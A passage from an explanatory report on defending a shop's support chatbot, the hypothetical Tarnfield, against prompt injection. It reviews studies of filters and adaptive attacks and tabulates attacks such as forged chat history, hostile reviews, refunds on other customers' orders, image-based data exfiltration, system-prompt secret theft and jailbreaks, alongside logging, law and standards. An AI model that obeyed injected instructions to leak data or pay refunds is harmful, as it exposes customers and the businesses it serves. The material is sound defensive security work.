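| Input and context | 31.5% | 5.8% |
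| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Together, the layers lowered attack success by 60.1 percentage points. This is less than the sum of their separate reductions (27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, a total of 79.6), although the paper claims it is more. The layers do complement one another, because if each had stopped its share of attacks independently, about 17% of attacks would have succeeded instead of 11.3%.

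The false positive rate for all three layers is hard to believe because it is lower than the rate for the input layer alone. A message that the input layer blocks stays blocked, so adding layers can't reduce false positives. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the context layer leaving fewer attacks for the output layer to catch, but false positives are harmless messages, which contain no attacks. The difference is less than one message in 224, so it could be a small error. A buyer should expect a rate closer to the 7% found for pairs of layers that include the output layer.

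There are other reasons to treat the paper's results with caution. Its counts of attacks from each source add up to 2,240, but its totals show 2,840. It attributes five of the 32 attacks that still succeeded to attacks being spread over several messages, although the team sent each message separately in the test. The team also made reworded copies of its attacks before dividing them into training and test sets, so some test attacks may closely resemble training attacks. The team did not test any attacks that were adapted to the defence.

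The median added delay was a modest 61 milliseconds. But the test counted only what the chatbot wrote, and at Tarnfield the output layer would run after the refund had been sent.

### A filter for known secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested how long different defences could protect secrets in a system prompt. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three invented secrets, such as an access token, and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. A second copy of the model attacked it with ten messages per round, kept the most successful ones and rewrote them for the next round. A scoring program gave 0.3 points for each exact secret in a reply, and less for the chatbot's name or phrases from its prompt. The table shows when each defence let through a reply that scored at least 0.9, the value of all three secrets.

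| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Patterns and an LLM check on the input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| Prompt that ranks its own text above the user's | 247 |
| Rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not in 500 |
| All of these together | Not in 500 |
| All except the output filter | Not in 500 |

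The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter alone. However, the scoring program checked for the same kind of exact match as the filter, so a perfect result was almost certain. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter.

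The last row of the table weakens the paper's conclusion that only output filtering withstood the attacks. Without the filter, the other defences worked much better together than any of them did alone. They let through 23 partial leaks in 5,000 attacks, and the worst scored 0.1, which is too low to include even one exact secret.

Such a filter suits a short list of fixed strings. Tarnfield's filter would have to ignore the rest of the prompt, because it includes information the chatbot is supposed to give customers, such as that they can return damaged goods within 30 days. Tarnfield can also keep its keys out of the prompt, so the filter would only catch keys left there by mistake. Deep and five of the other authors have addresses at Swept AI, a testing company that the paper repeatedly recommends, but they also advise keeping secrets out of prompts, which doesn't require buying a product.

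### Do filters earn their place?

Narisetty and colleagues argue that detection is the wrong approach. Web developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries rather than by getting better at recognising hostile ones. Filters that do well in initial tests have also often failed against stronger attacks. In the study of twelve defences that Fomin cited, most of the original evaluations reported almost no successful attacks, but adaptive attackers then succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

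Ma and colleagues' results show how a filter could create false confidence. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. When an LLM revised the attacks over six rounds, knowing only whether each one had worked, 28.0% succeeded. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

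The same experiment also gives a reason to use filters. Without any defence, the revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still prevented almost half of them. Many real attackers won't revise their attacks six times. A filter can also catch problems that permission checks don't cover, such as an abusive reply, and its alarms can warn a company that someone is trying to get in. Narisetty and colleagues accept that filters are useful as one layer of defence among several.

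Developers of filters acknowledge that filters have significant limits. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new ways to detect injections, says that detectors can't provide provable guarantees and that limiting what an agent may do remains the strongest protection. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how companies behave. A company that skips the login check because its filter scored well in tests is worse off than if it hadn't bought the filter.

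Tools that control agents' actions also need harder tests. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds such tools, but they criticise the field for relying on fixed attacks. They tested one tool, Progent, on a small open model. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary one, so it is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a capable attacker.

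If Tarnfield would turn off the refund tool when the filter failed for a day, the tool needs a better check. If it would leave the tool on, the filter is worth having as long as it blocks few enough honest customers.

### The controls applied to Tarnfield

The table lists the attacks from earlier sections. "Nothing" means that no single control fully stops the attack.

| Attack | What stops it | What only reduces it | Main cost |
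|---|---|---|---|
| Forged chat history | Keeping the history on the server | Stricter prompt | Work for the vendor |
| Hostile or false review | Keeping reviews out of the chatbot's store | Correct role, training, filter | No answers about other buyers' opinions |
| Free computing, or a flood of messages | Nothing | Spending cap, session limits, ban on coding | Limits can shut out real customers |
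| Harmful database query | Queries that programmers write in advance | Limited database account, rules in the prompt | Chatbot answers only planned questions |
| Web code in a reply | Showing it as plain text, also on staff screens | Browser rules, hidden cookies | Some formatting |
| Request to an internal address | Code that chooses the address, and network blocks | Model's refusals | No free web browsing |
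| Refund on another person's order | Matching the order to the login | Training, filter on tool requests, daily cap | Email refunds need an employee |
| False claim on one's own order | Nothing | Employee approval, request for a photo | Staff time |
| Account takeover through recovery | Proof of ownership before any link or change of address | Location check, alert on unusual numbers | Slower recovery for honest users |
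| Private data sent out in a picture | Blocking outside pictures | Filter, lookup that returns fewer details | Few pictures in replies |
| Theft of a secret from the prompt | Keeping the secret on the server | Output filter, rules in the prompt | A little programming |
| Staff chatbot showing restricted files | Permission check before retrieval | Rules in the prompt | Keeping permissions current |
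| Break-in at the vendor | Nothing on Tarnfield's side | Narrow credential, early deletion of chats | Less convenient integration |
| Jailbreak, or repeated attempts to pass a filter | Nothing | Provider's training, filters, limits on tries | False alarms |
| Review that sets off the filter on purpose | Leaving out that review and continuing | Better filter | Some useful reviews lost |

Tarnfield should start with the login check, which it can add itself because it controls the refund system. It should also disconnect the refund tool from the help desk until an employee reviews refunds that begin with an email. The vendor has to fix the chat history and the display of replies.

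### Testing before launch

Testers can check the permission rules by bypassing the model and sending hostile requests directly to the tools. The test fails if the server allows even one refund on another customer's order.

The whole chatbot needs a longer test, by people or programs that revise their attacks. Deep and colleagues tested a defence that puts rules at both the start and end of the prompt. The worst leak they had found scored 0.05 out of 1 after 25 rounds, and 0.95 by round 277. They warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overstate how well a defence works.

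Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user lets outside text determine the action. With PIGuard in place, revised attacks worked on 17% of fully specified requests, such as a change to a stated address, and on 54% of requests like "do everything on my to-do list". Tarnfield should therefore test open-ended requests, such as an employee telling the help-desk chatbot to deal with an email, as well as precise ones like Ruth's request for $180.

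Each round of tests also needs ordinary customers' questions, including some whose answers depend on instructions in a web page. Otherwise a defence that prevents the chatbot from doing its job can get a perfect score. The team should run these tests on a copy of the shop with pretend payments, and repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or how the chatbot retrieves text.

### What the logs need to show

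Suppose Ruth complains that the chatbot sent her to a fake refund page. If Tarnfield logged only her question and the reply, its employees couldn't tell which review had caused the problem. Tarnfield needs to log the retrieved text too, because the reviewer may have edited or deleted the review by the time an employee looks for it.

The log should also contain the exact request that the server sent to the model, including every message and its role, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the model version. Only this record would show that the server had labelled the review as a system message, or that a visitor had forged an earlier reply. Testers can also use it to rerun the conversation and check whether a fix works, though they may need several runs because the reply can vary.

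The framework of Ahmed and colleagues records less. It logs the session, the layer that raised an alarm, the detection method, the action taken and the time. The log would show that something had triggered the output check, but not which document had caused it. Two of the framework's features are worth copying. New entries can't overwrite old ones, and the system raises an alert when one session sets off many alarms or when the share of sessions with alarms rises unusually across the service.

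When a chatbot uses tools, the server should record what the model requested, which customer was logged in, whether the server allowed the request and what happened next. The chatbot's own description of what it did isn't enough, as the TicketOracle scenario with an empty response showed.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A request of 5,000 tokens is roughly 20 kilobytes of English text, so 100,000 such requests a day would take about 2 gigabytes before compression. Privacy is harder, because these logs bring together customers' addresses, orders and complaints. The server should remove passwords and access keys before saving anything, limit who can read the logs and delete them after a fixed period. The log viewer must also display everything as plain text, or web code from a recorded attack could run in the browser of the employee investigating it.

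## What do the law and security standards require?

A company that runs a support chatbot must protect the personal data it handles and report many leaks, but few laws specify how to secure the chatbot itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covers these chatbots. The EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity rules for chatbots only in high-risk uses, and those rules take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. US companies must follow state data-breach laws, and regulators can act against them for poor security. Most specific advice on prompt injection comes from voluntary guidance.

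### EU duties

Suppose Tarnfield sells tents to customers in the EU. The table shows how EU rules apply to the chat window on its website as of December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Covers Tarnfield's chat window? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection: security and breach notice | 25 May 2018 | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 | Probably not, if customers use it only in a browser |
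| Cyber Resilience Act: other duties | 11 December 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| AI Act: telling people they face an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Tarnfield is the controller of Ruth's order and chat, and its chatbot vendor is normally a processor. Both need security measures that suit the risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, explains in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that companies should consider the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people when choosing these measures. The law doesn't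 mention prompt injection, but a regulator could reasonably ask why a shop had left out a safeguard as basic as matching an order to the login.

Under GDPR, a personal data breach can happen without an attacker. If Tarnfield's staff chatbot shows a warehouse worker the payroll spreadsheet, that is an unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Tarnfield must tell the regulator about a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Tarnfield must also tell the people affected.

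The EDPB considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation first, but expects the company to begin it promptly and to have ways of detecting breaches. A shop that keeps no useful logs therefore can't use not knowing about a breach as an excuse.

A vendor that discovers a breach must tell Tarnfield "without undue delay", and Tarnfield's 72 hours to notify the regulator normally start when the vendor tells it. The vendor doesn't have to assess the risk first. GDPR sets no fixed deadline for the vendor, so a contract can usefully require notice within a day or two. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the regulator can penalise poor security separately.

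These deadlines may change, though the 72-hour limit applies for now. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, backed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches. This is a negotiating position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

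### Installed software and the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report certain flaws and attacks to the authorities. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies disclosed flaws mostly by choice before the Act took effect. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

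The duty to report a flaw begins when it is "actively exploited", which TechTarget explains means that attackers have used it in a real attack. This leaves out flaws like EchoLeak, which only researchers are known to have used. Severe incidents include someone adding malicious code to a product, as happened to LiteLLM six months before the duty took effect.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance includes phone apps but excludes ordinary websites and browser-only applications, unless they support the functions of a covered product. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that another EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, already covers digital service providers.

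If Tarnfield put its chatbot in a phone app, the Act would cover the app. It could also cover the server behind the chat, but only if the app needed that server for one of its functions and Tarnfield had designed it or taken responsibility for its design. A chatbot that a vendor built for hundreds of shops may not meet the second condition.

A plugin that a shop installs on its own server also seems to fit the definition. Some makers of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied may therefore have to report attacks that use forged chat histories, even though the shops that use the plugins don't have to.

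### The AI Act

The AI Act's transparency rule requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains. A provider is generally a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Whether that is Tarnfield or its vendor depends on their arrangement, but a clear notice in the chat window would suffice either way. The European Commission (2026) gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

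These are rules against deception. Ruth can learn from a notice that she is talking to a program, but the notice doesn't keep a stranger from getting her address.

Under the Act's cybersecurity duties, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most powerful ones, have had to secure those models since 2 August 2025. A shop that uses such a model does not have this duty. The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. This requirement seldom applies to a support chatbot because the Act defines high risk mainly by a system's purpose. The listed uses include selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery can also count. Tarnfield's chatbot is not high-risk, even though it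 can pay out money, but a chatbot that ranks job applicants probably would be.

On 29 June 2026, the Council of the European Union adopted an amendment that set new dates for the duties on high-risk AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

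### US breach laws and regulators

Every US state has a law requiring companies to tell residents about certain data breaches. Many also require a report to the state's attorney general, which is how Meta's account of the Instagram takeovers became public. Deadlines and definitions vary by state. Many of the laws cover a person's name only when it is combined with more sensitive data, such as a Social Security number or a bank account number with its access code. If a chatbot leaked Ruth's name, home address and tent order, many of these laws might not require Tarnfield to tell her, although GDPR would treat the leak as a personal data breach.

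In November, the Washington attorney general's office recommended that legislators extend state law to require notice when an AI agent gains access to residents' personal information without authorisation (Riley, 2026, *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*).

The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer regulator, described its broad mandate against unfair or deceptive practices in testimony to the Senate (FTC, 2026). That mandate doesn't include a checklist for chatbots, but a shop could face a claim of deception if it promised that only Ruth could see her orders while its chatbot gave them to anyone with the order number. Poor security can also count as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

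How the agency uses these powers depends partly on its leaders. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* describes a shift from novel uses of the general ban to established claims under specific laws, such as the children's privacy law, though the agency remained active in data security. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to supply information about chatbots that simulate human relationships. The orders were for a study with no immediate aim of enforcement, although Crowdfund Insider reported them under the headline *FTC Cracks Down on AI Chatbots and Student Loan Scams* (2025).

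The best-known state action over a chatbot company in late 2026 concerned privacy. Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, went bankrupt and planned to auction its users' private conversations on 1 December. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They objected to the lack of safeguards for these users. The case shows that stored chats could reach strangers through a bankruptcy sale, without a break-in.

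Ordinary data-security cases are a better guide to what might follow a break-in at a chatbot vendor. In October 2026, New York and Connecticut announced a $2.7 million settlement with a children's health network and the IT company that provided its network security, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The states alleged that the two had failed to protect the medical information of hundreds of thousands of patients. Both agreed to strengthen their login procedures and threat detection. After a break-in at a chatbot vendor, a regulator might likewise investigate the companies that rent the chatbot as well as the vendor.

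### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused the application.

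In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

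Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and found that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

The same reasoning could help Ruth if a false review led Tarnfield's chatbot to promise her free replacement poles and she bought a tent because of that promise. She would still need to show that Tarnfield had been careless, for instance by letting the chatbot present reviews as shop policy. The visitor who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell an SUV for one dollar would have a much weaker claim, because nobody can reasonably rely on a promise they obtained by a trick.

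The ruling doesn't settle who pays when a chatbot leaks data. If a hostile review makes the chatbot send Ruth's address to a stranger, she hasn't relied on a false statement, so she would need a different claim, such as breach of a duty to protect her data. A court would have to decide which precautions against prompt injection were reasonable and how to divide the loss among the shop, the vendor and the model provider, neither of which came up in Moffatt's case.

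The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The airline also failed to supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that did supply them might fare better.

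### What the guidance asks for

Security guidance isn't legally binding by itself, but a contract can make it binding. A regulator may also consult it when judging whether a company's security was adequate.

The best-known list of security risks for chatbots is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) revised in August using expert opinion and thousands of recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists them in order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the stores used for retrieval, and improper handling of output. Excessive agency, which means giving a chatbot more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

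OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. For Tarnfield, that means a narrower refund tool as well as a better prompt.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made OWASP's top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public records. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection did less harm than practitioners fear, or if companies kept too few logs to recognise it.

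A buyer shouldn't rely on the ranking to decide what to fix first. Improper handling of output is ranked last, but it exposed session cookies at Lenovo and let code run in a bank customer's session. A site that displays web code from its chatbot's replies should fix this flaw first.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots, and it discusses defences and their limits but doesn't rank risks. A tester can use it to check that a test plan includes both a visitor who types an attack and an outsider who can change a document that the chatbot reads.

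The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated on 13 March 2026, recommends that organisations monitor all data passing through the system, clean the model's replies before returning them and avoid defences that depend on a secret, such as where the user's text sits in the prompt. It also recommends continuous automated tests, because safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model or version to another. The advice on testing suits a shop whose vendor can change the model at any time.

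It has much less detail than OWASP's list on limiting a chatbot's tools, and its call to monitor everything "without exception" needs care, because a full record of customers' conversations is itself personal data that someone could steal. The NCSC, also part of the UK government, gives clearer advice on designing a system whose model an attacker may fool.

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)*, from the EDPB's Support Pool of Experts, offers a method for assessing privacy risks and uses a customer-service chatbot as its first worked example. Outside contractors wrote it, and it isn't the EDPB's official position, so it has less authority than the board's guidelines on breaches.

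The guidance also uses different terms. NIST separates attacks typed by the user from those hidden in outside content, while OWASP puts both under one entry, prompt injection. *AI Insights* describes jailbreaking as gaining access to a model's internal workings. This is misleading, because a user can jailbreak a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon without learning anything about how the model works. A buyer whose supplier reports a test for "prompt injection" should ask which attacks it included.

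### How flaws get reported and numbered

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. This only works if someone reads the report, and Eurostar overlooked one sent by email. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers who find a flaw in a component, such as a free software library, to tell whoever maintains it, unless the maintainer already knows or no longer exists.

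Many flaws then get a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign the numbers, and large vendors often assign them for their own products. The login bypass in Google's Dialogflow, for example, is CVE-2025-13427. The number lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name, and the entry usually lists the affected versions. A related catalogue, CWE, numbers general types of weakness, and MITRE ATLAS describes methods of attacking AI systems. OWASP links its ten risks to both, which helps an assessor recognise the same fault under different names.

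A flaw with a CVE number can still receive different severity ratings, as EchoLeak did. The CVE catalogue is also most useful for software that customers install. LibreChat users, for example, needed to know which version to replace. But only the vendor can repair an online chatbot, and customers may never learn what the vendor changed.

Prompt injection is harder to catalogue because it may not involve a faulty line of code, and there may be no version in which the attack always fails. A vendor can reasonably object to assigning a separate vulnerability number to every wording that works. Researchers can answer that customers need a warning if an attacker can steal the contents of their mailbox, even if the attack exploits a known weakness of all such models.

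Vendors and researchers also disagree about who is responsible for a flaw. If a plugin labels a customer review with the "system" role, the plugin's maker can correct the label. If the label is correct and the model follows instructions in the review anyway, the weakness is in the model, but the shop chose to give that model access to customers' addresses. Each company can therefore blame another. Agreement is also harder because researchers gain rewards and publicity from findings that count as flaws, while a long list of flaws can embarrass a vendor.

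In some cases, the boundary test from the argument over Eurostar's chatbot is enough to distinguish a product fault, such as a rude reply, from a vulnerability, such as a hidden instruction that sends out Ruth's address. But applying the test requires understanding the whole attack, and the bank whose chatbot ran code from an invoice did not understand it at first.

Tarnfield can settle part of this argument in its contract with the vendor. The contract could define a security flaw as any input that lets someone see another customer's data or trigger a payment they aren't entitled to, whether the cause is in the code or the model. The vendor would then have to investigate a reported flaw even if it never received a CVE number.
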